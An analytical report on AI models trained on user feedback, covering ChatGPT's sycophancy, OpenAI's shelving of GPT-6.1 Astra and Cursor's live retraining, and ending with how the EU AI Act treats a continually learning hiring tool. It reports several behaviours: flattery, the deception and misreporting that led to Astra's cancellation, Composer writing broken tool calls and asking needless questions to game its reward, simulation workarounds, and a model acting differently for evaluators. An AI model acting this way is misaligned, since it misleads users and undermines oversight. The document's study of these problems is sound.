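These results show what training on ratings can produce, but not how often this happens with real people. Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected trouble and gave the model clues about who was vulnerable. Unlike their models, HH flattered people so indiscriminately that users were mocking it within a weekend. A chatbot that manipulated one user in fifty would have drawn far fewer complaints, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's process at the time would have caught it.

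### Later evidence on where sycophancy comes from

Ignoring users' ratings may not be enough to prevent sycophancy, because training a chatbot to be friendly can also unintentionally make it more agreeable. A later paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), found that training models for a warmer tone raised their error rates by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and about 11 points when the user also stated a belief.

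Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for the stage of training at which sycophancy appears. They ran three tests on three small models whose developers had published a copy from every stage. The tests measured whether each copy drops a correct answer when the user objects, adopts the user's opinions, and protects the user's self-image when giving advice.

Most of the sycophancy was present before the models were trained on people's preferences. Models that had only learned to imitate example answers already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

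This is good evidence against the common view that human preferences are the main source of sycophancy. But it doesn't rule out the ratings as a cause in the case of HH. The three models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and their developers used prepared sets of preferences rather than the clicks of hundreds of millions of customers. OpenAI also compared two versions of a model that had both been through every stage, and the later one was noticeably worse.

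The findings fit OpenAI's explanation better than they first seem to. If a model picks up a tendency to flatter from the text and examples it imitates, later training has to restrain that tendency. SmolLM3, one of the models Yang and colleagues tested, abandoned correct answers under pressure 53% of the time after the imitation stage and 43% of the time in its final form. Anything that weakens the restraint will let the flattery return, and users' ratings could plausibly have weakened it. A tendency learned by imitation would also explain why GG was sycophantic before OpenAI added the extra signal. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for people's well-being, still describes sycophancy as a predictable result of rewarding affirmation, because affirming answers tend to do well in short evaluations.

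### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality, as reasons to stop a release. It would do this based on testers' judgement or indirect measurements, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

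Those commitments address the decision that went wrong in April, since a tester's doubts could now outweigh a successful A/B test. But OpenAI still decides how much weight to give each. Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outside verification.

The company also said it would revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This is better than counting clicks, but if OpenAI measures satisfaction by whether people keep coming back, it may reward dependence. In a month-long study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more, but it is poor evidence that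 a product is doing someone good.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated users less. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the campaign group Common Sense Media found it better at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. Some users complained that it was cold. In October, according to four employees, Turley told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI had changed its release process but still had a commercial reason to please users.

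### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI applied the new policy in September 2026 to a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, said the company dropped the release over concerns researchers had raised during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

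According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI wrote that it had used deception evaluations mostly to track its overall progress, not to block a launch directly. Sixteen months later, it cancelled a launch partly because of deception. It made that decision before the planned release, based on its own tests, whereas in 2025 it had given more weight to customers' reactions than to its testers. The cancellation is the best public evidence that OpenAI took its promise to block releases seriously.

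It is only one case, though, and an easier one. Users will be angry if they find that an agent has lied about its work, so OpenAI's commercial interests and its safety tests favored roughly the same decision. With HH they conflicted, because users liked the fault. A model that customers loved in an A/B test but testers distrusted would be a harder test of the policy.

Moving the decision inside the company means customers are no longer the first to encounter a fault, but testing can still affect people outside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, places alignment testing, which checks whether a model does what people intend, under "internal deployment", before public release. An agent that OpenAI runs internally can still act on other people's computers. IANS noted OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had accessed government websites in the United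 States and Australia in unintended ways, although the reports did not link those cases to GPT-6.1 Astra.

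## A coding assistant retrained on live traffic every few hours

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o every few months. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has released new versions of two of its models several times a day, training each on programmers' reactions to the previous version. Its engineers had publicly described both systems by March 2026. Cursor (2026) announced on August 14 that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. The editor became Grok Build on November 30 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

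### Tab and the choice to suggest nothing

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit. It runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

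Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes even a perfect model couldn't know what the programmer was about to do. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, added a filter for this in 2022. Parth Thakkar found that the filter scored each suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to make fewer bad suggestions.

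In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability *p* of acceptance, showing it earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The expected reward is positive only if *p* is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted earns 0.15 on average. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing. Cursor can move the threshold by changing the rewards. It would be 40% with rewards of 0.6 for an acceptance and −0.4 for a rejection. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump to another place in the code and suggest something there.

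This kind of reinforcement learning, in which each reward adjusts the probability of the choice that earned it, is called policy gradient. With the numbers above, an acceptance pushes the model three times as hard as a rejection. Nobody tells the model how likely a suggestion is to succeed, but Jackson and his co-authors presume that it forms some internal estimate.

Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step, which allows 12 to 16 checkpoints a day. If traffic is even through the day, each checkpoint serves roughly 25 to 33 million requests before the next replaces it.

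The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the gain came from removing bad ones. For example, if programmers had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, the new model would have made 79 suggestions instead, and they would have rejected about 54 of them, down from 75.

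### Why training requires a release

Policy gradient training rests on a theorem about the average reward *J* of a model with parameters *θ*:

∇<sub>θ</sub>*J* = E[*r* ∇<sub>θ</sub> log *π<sub>θ</sub>*(*y* | *x*)].

The left side is the change in the parameters that would raise the average reward fastest. The right side is an average that engineers can estimate from users' reactions, but only if the suggestions *y* come from the model they are updating. After one update, the reactions they have collected are to the previous model's suggestions.

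Suppose version 1 made a certain suggestion in 80% of similar situations, and version 2 makes it in 20%. Version 1's records contain four times too many reactions to that suggestion, so engineers can correct for this by giving each one a quarter of the weight. The correction works badly when version 1 rarely made a suggestion that version 2 makes often, because a few reactions have to count for many. It can't work at all for a suggestion that version 1 never made, since nobody has reacted to it.

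The next training step for Cursor's Tab model depended on people using the current version, so Cursor had to "deploy the new model to users and see how it behaves", as Jackson and colleagues put it. Each release was both deployment and testing, because it gave programmers a working product and gave Cursor the data for its next training step. Tesla, by contrast, can also learn from recordings of people driving with its software switched off.

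The theorem doesn't require those people to be customers. Cursor could pay programmers to react to the new version instead, but if each triggered 2,500 requests an hour, it would need about 6,700 of them at work to collect 25 million requests in an hour and a half. Simulated users would be cheaper but less accurate. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer. So Cursor has to release the new version to train on customers' real reactions, and it chose that kind of training because the data were better and the customers were already there.

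No authority seems to have considered whether this was a test. Cursor decided when to release each version and what to measure, and US law generally didn't require it to ask anybody else.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer does larger jobs than Tab. A programmer describes a change, and the model reads files, edits code and runs commands until it has finished. Cursor trained it mostly in simulated projects, then added training on live use:

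1. Programmers work with the current checkpoint, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from these sessions.
2. Software converts the programmers' reactions into reward signals.
3. Cursor adjusts all the model's parameters to raise the reward.
4. The new checkpoint goes through automated evaluations, which look for significant declines.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint to people who use Auto, the setting that picks a model for them.

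The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor could release up to about 1,750 checkpoints a year, or nearly five a day. Because the cycle is short, the training data comes from a model close to the current one. With older data, Cursor's engineers would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it still helped.

They compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test among Auto users.

| Measure | Change |
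|---|---|
| Edits by the agent that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Users who send a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The engineers published no sample sizes or margins of error with these figures. All of them improved, but the first two measure satisfaction, not the quality of the code. If an edit introduces a security hole that the programmer doesn't notice, the edit stays in the code and the programmer probably won't complain, so it counts as a success on both measures.

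### Two faults that Composer learned from live use

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the designers wanted. Composer learned at least two ways to do this from its live training.

The first involved tools, such as the command that opens a file. Cursor originally left examples with incorrect tool calls out of the training data. Composer then learned to write broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task.

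Suppose, for illustration, that a success earns 1 and a failure −1, and that Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task. A real attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns 0 because Cursor discarded such calls. Training made failed attempts less likely, and because the probabilities of all the model's possible actions add up to 1, broken calls became more likely without being rewarded directly. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

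The other fault was excessive caution. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, so it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. It learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward made it better to stop asking and do the work. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have dropped sharply. Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring live use and changed the reward.

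Tab's reward has the same feature, since showing nothing earns 0. In Tab this works as Cursor intended, because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing. But a programmer who asks Composer for a change and gets an unnecessary question has to answer it before Composer does any work.

Because of these faults, some Cursor users got a failed command instead of a real attempt, and others had to explain requests that were already clear. Jackson and colleagues don't report how they found the broken calls, how long either fault lasted or how many people it affected. A fault that lasted a week could have persisted through more than 30 checkpoints.

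When a model cheats in a simulation, no customer loses time. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a project. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled Java files. Cursor found these workarounds with monitoring tools.

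Cursor's engineers argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users want their work done, so each attempt to cheat "essentially becomes a bug report". This seems right for faults that annoy people, but less so for faults they like or can't see. ChatGPT's users rewarded flattery, and Composer's users may leave insecure code in place. The engineers also write that a higher reward means a better model if the reward "truly captures what users want", but the reward failed to do this in both of Composer's faults.

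### The argument that evaluations expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative made its argument about learning systems with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware and gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities. The developer releases it, and its parameters then change whenever users accept, reject or correct its work. After six months, the evaluators' report may be wrong in three ways:

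- CodeBot has learned more about attacking software from security researchers who discuss their work with it.
- It refuses less often. Users who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate reason, so training on their satisfaction teaches it to give way.
- It has learned to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask, and it is more careful with them than with ordinary users.

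This can happen without an attacker, because an evaluation describes the model that was tested, and learning can change the properties the evaluators tested for. Wilf-Townsend notes that this also affects some laws, which decide which models to regulate by the computing power used to train them. Training compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable if models gain abilities after release.

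He also worries about who would be liable if an insurance agent, over time, unintentionally taught a tool that learns to discriminate against clients. The agent would have caused the problem without understanding it, and the developer who understood the model would no longer control it.

Cursor's practice addresses much of this concern. Cursor evaluates each Composer checkpoint before release and keeps it fixed while people use it, so programmers get the model that passed the tests until a new checkpoint replaces it about five hours later. Cursor also trains one shared model on its own computers, which keeps control with the people who understand the model best. If Composer learns a bad habit, Cursor is almost certainly the party that could have prevented it.

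The argument applies more strongly to outside evaluators, who can't keep up with a new checkpoint every few hours. They would have to rely on Cursor's own tests for most checkpoints, and those tests measure only certain things.

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the tests. CursorBench consists of tasks from the company's own engineers' coding sessions. The median task involves 181 changed lines, but the median description is only 390 characters, so the model has to work out what the engineer meant. Other tests cover ambiguous requests, following instructions, code quality, interruptions, and questions the model should answer without editing anything. None of the tests listed in the report checks whether the model will help write malware. If Composer began to refuse such requests less often, as CodeBot does, it could still pass every listed test.

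The tests can also miss small declines. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks and a model completes 60% of them. If the results for two checkpoints are independent, chance alone can produce a difference of four percentage points. A loss of 0.05 points per update would therefore go unnoticed between consecutive checkpoints, but at the fastest update rate it would add up to about seven points in a month. The FDA's approach to medical software, in which makers also compare each version with the original, would catch this. It is unclear whether Cursor makes such a comparison.

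Composer may also behave differently in a test. Federico Cassano, who works on Composer at Cursor, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one. This makes the third of CodeBot's problems less hypothetical, though it isn't evidence that Composer hides anything from evaluators. It is also a reason to monitor live use in addition to testing, since live monitoring is how Cursor noticed the excess of clarifying questions.

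### Limits on drift, update logs and triggers

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that developers keep a learning model within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. The difficulty is deciding what to measure. One candidate is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same responses:

*D* = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *π*<sub>new</sub>(*y* | *x*) log [*π*<sub>new</sub>(*y* | *x*) / *π*<sub>old</sub>(*y* | *x*)].

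It is zero if the models behave identically. Cursor already uses this measure in Composer 2's simulated training to restrain changes in the model.

However, an average can hide an important change. Suppose the old version refused a request for malware 99% of the time and the new one refuses 90% of the time, so it now complies ten times as often. If we classify each response as either "refuse" or "comply", the divergence for that request is about 0.14. If ten of 10,000 test requests are like this one and responses to the rest haven't changed, the average divergence is 0.00014, which would satisfy almost any limit. A useful limit would have to apply separately to each behaviour that matters, so somebody would have to list those behaviours in advance.

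Update logs would help after something goes wrong. A log could record which data went into each checkpoint, what the reward was at the time, how the checkpoint did in its evaluations and who received it. An investigator could then find which update led Composer to start breaking its tool calls, and count the people affected. But a log that kept the training data itself would contain a lot of other people's code.

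Triggers for re-evaluation could include a set number of updates, a certain amount of drift, a change in the reward or a change measured in live use. For example, if the share of responses with edits fell by a tenth, the developer would have to stop releasing checkpoints until someone had found out why. Cursor already monitors that share, so an outside rule would mainly remove its discretion to keep releasing them. A trigger based on reward changes seems particularly sensible for Composer, because both faults came from how Cursor calculated the reward and both fixes changed the model's incentives again.

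A model that is evaluated frequently may learn from the tests. An outside evaluator using an ordinary Cursor account could inadvertently add test questions to the training data unless she first changed her privacy settings. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* had described CursorBench, the company's own benchmark, as free of such contamination, but in July Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* disclosed that an old copy of Cursor's code had accidentally gone into that model's training. This gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench, though the company didn't know how large.

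The Oxford proposal also includes keeping the parts of a model that learn separate from the parts responsible for safe behaviour. Composer would need a different design for this, because its live training changes every parameter. Regulators could instead monitor a learning model continuously, although Wilf-Townsend warns that monitoring individual users' versions would raise serious privacy concerns. The initiative acknowledges that none of its proposals is fully developed.

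### What users agreed to

According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company doesn't train on the data of customers who switch on a setting called Privacy Mode. If the setting is off, Cursor may store a customer's code, prompts and actions in the editor and use them "to improve our AI features and train our models". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, found the same wording in force on September 9, 2026.

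Cursor's help page *Privacy and data* says that Privacy Mode is on by default for teams and that other users can switch it on in their settings. The consultancy Equal Experts' June 2025 guidance, *Cursor*, likewise told people on free and individual paid plans to enable it themselves. Someone working alone therefore has to find the setting to get the protection that teams have from the start. If that person is a freelancer, the code may also belong to a client who hasn't agreed to its use.

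Privacy Mode controls what happens to a user's data, not which version of the model the user gets. A team with the setting on could still receive a checkpoint that was trained on the reactions of people with it off and that broke the team's tool calls. Someone who knew about the live training could probably avoid the new checkpoints by choosing a model manually instead of using Auto. Cursor asked for permission to use people's data, but it doesn't appear to have asked whether they wanted to try each new checkpoint.

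Other large companies have similar defaults. In 2025, Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University examined the privacy policies of six American AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and concluded that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. GitHub announced in March 2026 that it would start training on individual Copilot customers' interactions unless they opted out. Business customers usually have stronger protection.

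European data protection law requires a company, whatever settings it offers, to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and to have a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that people's rights don't outweigh. Much code isn't personal data, but prompts can be, and so can customer records that a programmer pastes in while debugging. In December 2024, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that legitimate interest can justify training an AI model if the company needs the data and has weighed the effects on people. If a company relies on consent instead, users can withdraw it, but this doesn't make earlier training unlawful. With a five-hour cycle, their data may have shaped several checkpoints before they withdraw.

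The stated purpose of data collection matters because the use of the data can change. An EU advisory body wrote in 2013 that "improving users' experience" is usually too vague a purpose. Cursor's terms are clearer because they mention training. But in July 2026 the company reported that trillions of tokens of Cursor data had gone into Grok 4.5, a model it built with SpaceXAI for finance and legal work as well as programming. A programmer who left Privacy Mode off in 2025 might have expected to improve a coding assistant, but would have had little reason to expect their data to help train a model for finance and legal work.

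In February 2026, Cursor had promised in its listing in Slack's *Browse Apps* that it would never use such data for "third-party training". Training a model jointly with another company is at least close to that, although nobody has established that Cursor broke the promise. SpaceX completed its purchase a few weeks later. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported on a related internal inquiry, but it is unclear what the staff found.

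Sharing data also carried a security risk. On November 13, 2026, Cursor disclosed in *An update on our recent security incident* that an attacker had copied records of coding sessions from storage it shared with Fireworks, a supplier. The sessions had Privacy Mode off, and Cursor had permission to train on them. The theft exposed the records of fewer than 0.05% of users who had Privacy Mode off. A few records contained working credentials, which the attacker used to get into Cursor's internal tools and eventually put a malicious extension in its marketplace. Up to 5,000 people may have received the extension.

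Most of the stolen records dated from 2025. Live training requires reactions to the current checkpoint, so records lose most of their value for that purpose within hours. Cursor had kept these for what it called "historical offline analysis". A rule requiring data collected for live training to be deleted after a few days would have barely affected the training and would have left the attacker much less to steal.

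### General-purpose models in late 2026

When the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published its argument in January 2026, it thought continual learning at scale was still some way off for the most advanced models. Less than three months later, Cursor had published its account of Composer, which showed that a company could retrain a large language model on its customers' reactions several times a day. However, Composer specialized in programming, and each checkpoint stayed fixed while in use.

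No large developer appears to have released a general-purpose model whose parameters change continuously as the public uses it. Grok 4.5 learned from Cursor's users, but only before it was released as a named version. Its successors seem to follow the same order. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reported in November that Grok 4.8 had finished its initial training and would go through reinforcement learning before a limited release.

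It is also unclear whether Cursor still retrains Composer every five hours. Its announcement of Composer 2.5 describes training in simulated projects but doesn't mention the live cycle. In the earlier account, the engineers planned to adapt the cycle to longer jobs, where a user might return only after several hours to judge the finished work. They were also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, each trained on that organisation's use.

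## A hiring tool that keeps learning under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is one of the few laws with rules for systems that learn after release. The strictest of these rules apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The high-risk list includes software that filters or ranks job applicants, but not coding assistants such as Cursor's.

Sorter is an invented product that shows how these rules work. A small European company sells it to employers, who use it to rank applications for office jobs. Recruiters look at the ranking and decide whom to interview. Each month the company retrains one shared model on those decisions and sends the new version to every employer.

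The Act can exempt a listed system from the high-risk rules if it performs only a preparatory task, but it never exempts one that profiles people. Sorter profiles people, so the company couldn't avoid those rules by arguing that ranking is only preparatory.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the main duties for hiring tools by 16 months because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

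| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The Act's definitions, its bans, and its exclusion for research and testing |
| August 2, 2026 | Rules on testing in real-world conditions (Articles 60 and 61) |
| December 9, 2026 | New EU rules on liability for defective products |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for every country to have a regulatory sandbox |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for hiring tools, including the first assessment and the rule on feedback loops (Article 15(4)) |
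| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The rules on reassessing a changed system (Article 43(4)) and monitoring it after sale (Article 72) formally began to apply in August 2026. They can have little effect on Sorter before December 2027, when the Act first classes it as high-risk and requires its maker to assess it.

Suppose the company tests Sorter in the summer of 2027 and releases it in January 2028.

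### Testing on real applicants

Article 2(8) exempts from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a system is on the market or in service. The company can therefore train Sorter on old applications and test it in its own office without following the Act, though data protection law still applies.

The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. *Recital 141*, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory introduction, justifies special safeguards by "the possible consequences of such testing on individuals". A fault in Sorter lowers a test score in the office, but in a live vacancy the same fault can keep someone from getting an interview.

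The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Such a test doesn't count as marketing if the company meets all the legal conditions. A company that doesn't meet them may have marketed an unassessed system, much as testing an autonomous car without a permit counts as deployment in California.

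Suppose ten employers agree to try Sorter on 3,000 applicants. The EU AI Act's *Article 60* sets these main conditions:

- The company sends a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision.
- It registers the test in an EU database.
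- It signs an agreement with the employers about who is responsible for what, and qualified people oversee the test.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months. The company can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why.
- The people taking part give informed consent.
- It must be possible to reverse and disregard Sorter's recommendations.

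Under Article 61, before applicants consent to the test, they must be told its aims, how long it will last, any inconvenience it may cause, and how to ask for a recommendation to be reversed. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and can ask the company to delete their data. But withdrawal doesn't affect anything already done, so the company probably wouldn't have to undo any training it had finished.

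Both consent and reversal are difficult in hiring. Someone who badly wants a job may be afraid to refuse consent, even if the employer promises to treat everyone equally. And if Sorter wrongly ranks an applicant 180th out of 200, correcting the ranking won't help her once the employer has hired someone else.

The safest solution is for recruiters to read every application and choose whom to interview before they see Sorter's ranking. At five minutes each, 3,000 applications would take 250 hours, or 25 hours per employer. That is manageable, but the company would learn little about what recruiters do when they rely on the tool.

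The 2026 amendment barely changed these conditions for Sorter, because Article 60 already covered hiring tools. The amendment extended the article to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. A new Article 60a also lets countries allow tests of AI in other products, including cars and machinery. A country that does so must require an agreed testing plan and most of Article 60's protections, including informed consent. It doesn't have to require that the AI's decisions be reversible, presumably because some outcomes, such as a collision, can't be reversed.

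### Regulatory sandboxes

The company could instead apply to join a regulatory sandbox. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) quotes the Act's definition of a sandbox as "a controlled framework set up by a competent authority", where companies can develop, train and test an innovative system for a limited time. The authority advises the company and afterwards writes a report that the company can use in its assessment. The authorities won't fine a company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but the company remains liable for any damage.

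Legal scholars have found the overlap between sandboxes and Article 60 confusing. The article covers tests "outside AI regulatory sandboxes", but the Act also requires authorities to check that real-world tests inside a sandbox comply with Article 60. The protection from fines under the Act that sandboxes offer may also make little difference, since most duties begin only at release, after the sandbox project ends. On this view, companies would join a sandbox mainly for advice, whereas Article 60 lets them try an unassessed system on real people.

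The amendment removed one source of confusion by requiring the sandbox plan to include any real-world testing plan, so a company doesn't need two plans. An authority can also waive the six-month limit inside a sandbox. But sandbox work must still happen before release and for a limited time, so Sorter couldn't stay in a sandbox while the company sold it.

Finding a sandbox in time may also be hard. The amendment gave countries an extra year, until August 2027, to open one. According to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026), the European Commission began consulting on common rules for sandboxes only in December 2025. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025), a law article, identifies three challenges: giving authorities the capacity to run sandboxes, getting them to coordinate with one another, and attracting companies to join.

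### What counts as a release

The Act's main duties begin when a company places a system on the market or puts it into service. Placing on the market means making the system available in the EU for the first time. Putting into service means supplying it for first use directly to a deployer, such as an employer, or using it in-house for its intended purpose.

A trial can meet these definitions even if it is free. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that a company can put a system into service without charging for it. A company can also place a system on the market for free if it supplies the system as part of its business. The word "beta" has no legal effect, so if the company lets any employer download a free beta of Sorter, it has released it.

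It is less clear whether a private preview for a few chosen customers counts as a release. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank paper from a project that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, describes the tradeoff. Counting every test outside the company as a release would place heavy burdens on firms that update their products often, but counting too few would deprive the Act of much of its effect.

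It is fairly clear that a preview of Sorter that ranks real applicants either meets the conditions of Article 60 or is a release. But CERRE finds no similar testing route for systems that aren't high-risk, so their makers have more reason to worry about what counts as a release.

Before releasing Sorter in January 2028, the company must carry out a conformity assessment, in which it checks the tool against the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight. For hiring tools, the company does this assessment itself. Employers must then tell applicants that they are using a high-risk AI system, but they don't need the applicants' consent.

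If the company released Sorter two months earlier, in November 2027, it might avoid the high-risk duties. These apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after December 2, 2027. The original Act treats a significant change as equivalent to a "substantial modification", which is a change the maker did not foresee in its first assessment. But a tool released in November might never have had that assessment.

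The company could therefore argue that monthly retraining leaves Sorter's design unchanged, and keep selling it to private employers under the old rules. A regulator could answer that a retrained model with a new bias has changed significantly, even if its code is the same, and it is unclear who would win.

### Learning from recruiters' choices

Article 15(4) requires makers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate feedback loops, or reduce them as far as possible. In a feedback loop, a system's biased outputs affect the data it later learns from. Makers must also mitigate any loops that remain.

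Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply for a job and are equally well qualified. Sorter has a slight bias and puts 12 men and 8 women in the top 20. The recruiter reads only those 20 applications and invites half of each group, so 6 men and 4 women get interviews.

If the company treats everyone else as rejected, its training data will show that recruiters invited 12% of the men and 8% of the women. Sorter will learn to rank men higher, although the recruiter gave equal treatment to the men and women she read about. If the next version puts 14 men and 6 women in the top 20, the figures will be 14% for men and 6% for women, and recruiters will seem to prefer men even more strongly.

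The company can partly fix this by training only on applications that someone read, since recruiters invited 50% of the applicants they read about in each group. But it would learn nothing about people whose applications Sorter ranks too low for anyone to read. To find out whether they are good candidates, it could give two of the top 20 places to randomly chosen applicants. In 1,000 vacancies, up to 2,000 people would lose their place in the top 20 to someone Sorter had ranked lower.

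This kind of exploration might be the best way to comply with Article 15(4), but it is also an experiment on applicants who haven't agreed to take part.

The company also needs to know whom its tool disadvantages. To measure bias against ethnic minorities, it may need data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU law specially protects. The law allows such use in exceptional cases if other data would not be enough, but the company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when the storage period ends, whichever comes first. This deletion requirement suits a locked system better than Sorter, because next month's retraining could bring the bias back.

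### Which retraining needs a new assessment

A substantial modification is a change that the maker didn't foresee or plan in its first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes its intended purpose. After such a change, the law treats the system as new, so it needs a new assessment.

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning. A change to such a system and its performance is not a substantial modification if the maker determined the change in advance and described it in the technical documentation. The 2026 amendment did not change this rule.

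Suppose the company measures accuracy as the share of pairs of applicants that Sorter puts in the same order as a panel of experienced recruiters. In its first assessment, the company declares that it will retrain Sorter each month on recruiters' choices, keep accuracy between 80% and 88%, and keep accuracy for men and for women within 3 percentage points of each other. The original version has an accuracy of 83%, with a difference of 1 point between men and women.

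| New version | Accuracy | Difference between men and women | New assessment before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary retraining | 85% | 2 points | No |
| B: ordinary retraining | 78% | 2 points | Almost certainly |
| C: ordinary retraining | 85% | 6 points | Almost certainly |
| D: ordinary retraining | 91% | 1 point | Perhaps not |
| E: also analyses applicants' videos | 85% | 2 points | Very likely |
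| F: also ranks employees for promotion | 85% | 2 points | Yes |

Version A stays within the limits, so the company can release it. Version B falls below the level the company had said was good enough. The company could avoid a new assessment by discarding it and keeping the old version.

Version C is more accurate than the original, but it judges 88% of pairs of men correctly and only 82% of pairs of women. If the company had declared only an accuracy range, it could argue that this version was within its plan. But the better reading is that the exception covers only changes the company described, and the company hadn't described a larger gap between men and women. CERRE gives almost the same case, routine retraining that slightly shifts performance across groups, as an example of uncertainty about when a modification becomes substantial.

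Version D performs above the declared range, so Article 43(4) doesn't protect it, but that alone doesn't make the change substantial. If the improvement doesn't weaken Sorter's compliance in some other way, the company arguably needs only to update its documents and the accuracy figure it gives employers.

Versions E and F perform as well as version A, but the company didn't plan for either. Video analysis brings new data and new risks, and ranking employees for promotion is a new purpose. If an employer made either change itself, it could become the system's legal provider and would then have to carry out the assessment.

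A declared range is useful only if the company can tell whether a version is inside it. If Sorter orders 81% of 1,000 independent pairs correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78.6% to 83.4%, so the true figure could easily be below the 80% minimum. With 10,000 pairs, the interval would be 80.2% to 81.8%, which is enough to show that the version is above the minimum.

The company could also make things easier for itself by declaring a range of 60% to 95%. CERRE notes that makers have a "strategic choice" about how broad to make the first assessment. Sorter would have to meet the Act's requirements everywhere in that range, and a regulator could object that 60% is too low. But the company approves its own plan, whereas a medical device maker needs the FDA to accept its plan. A regulator may not look at Sorter's plan until someone complains.

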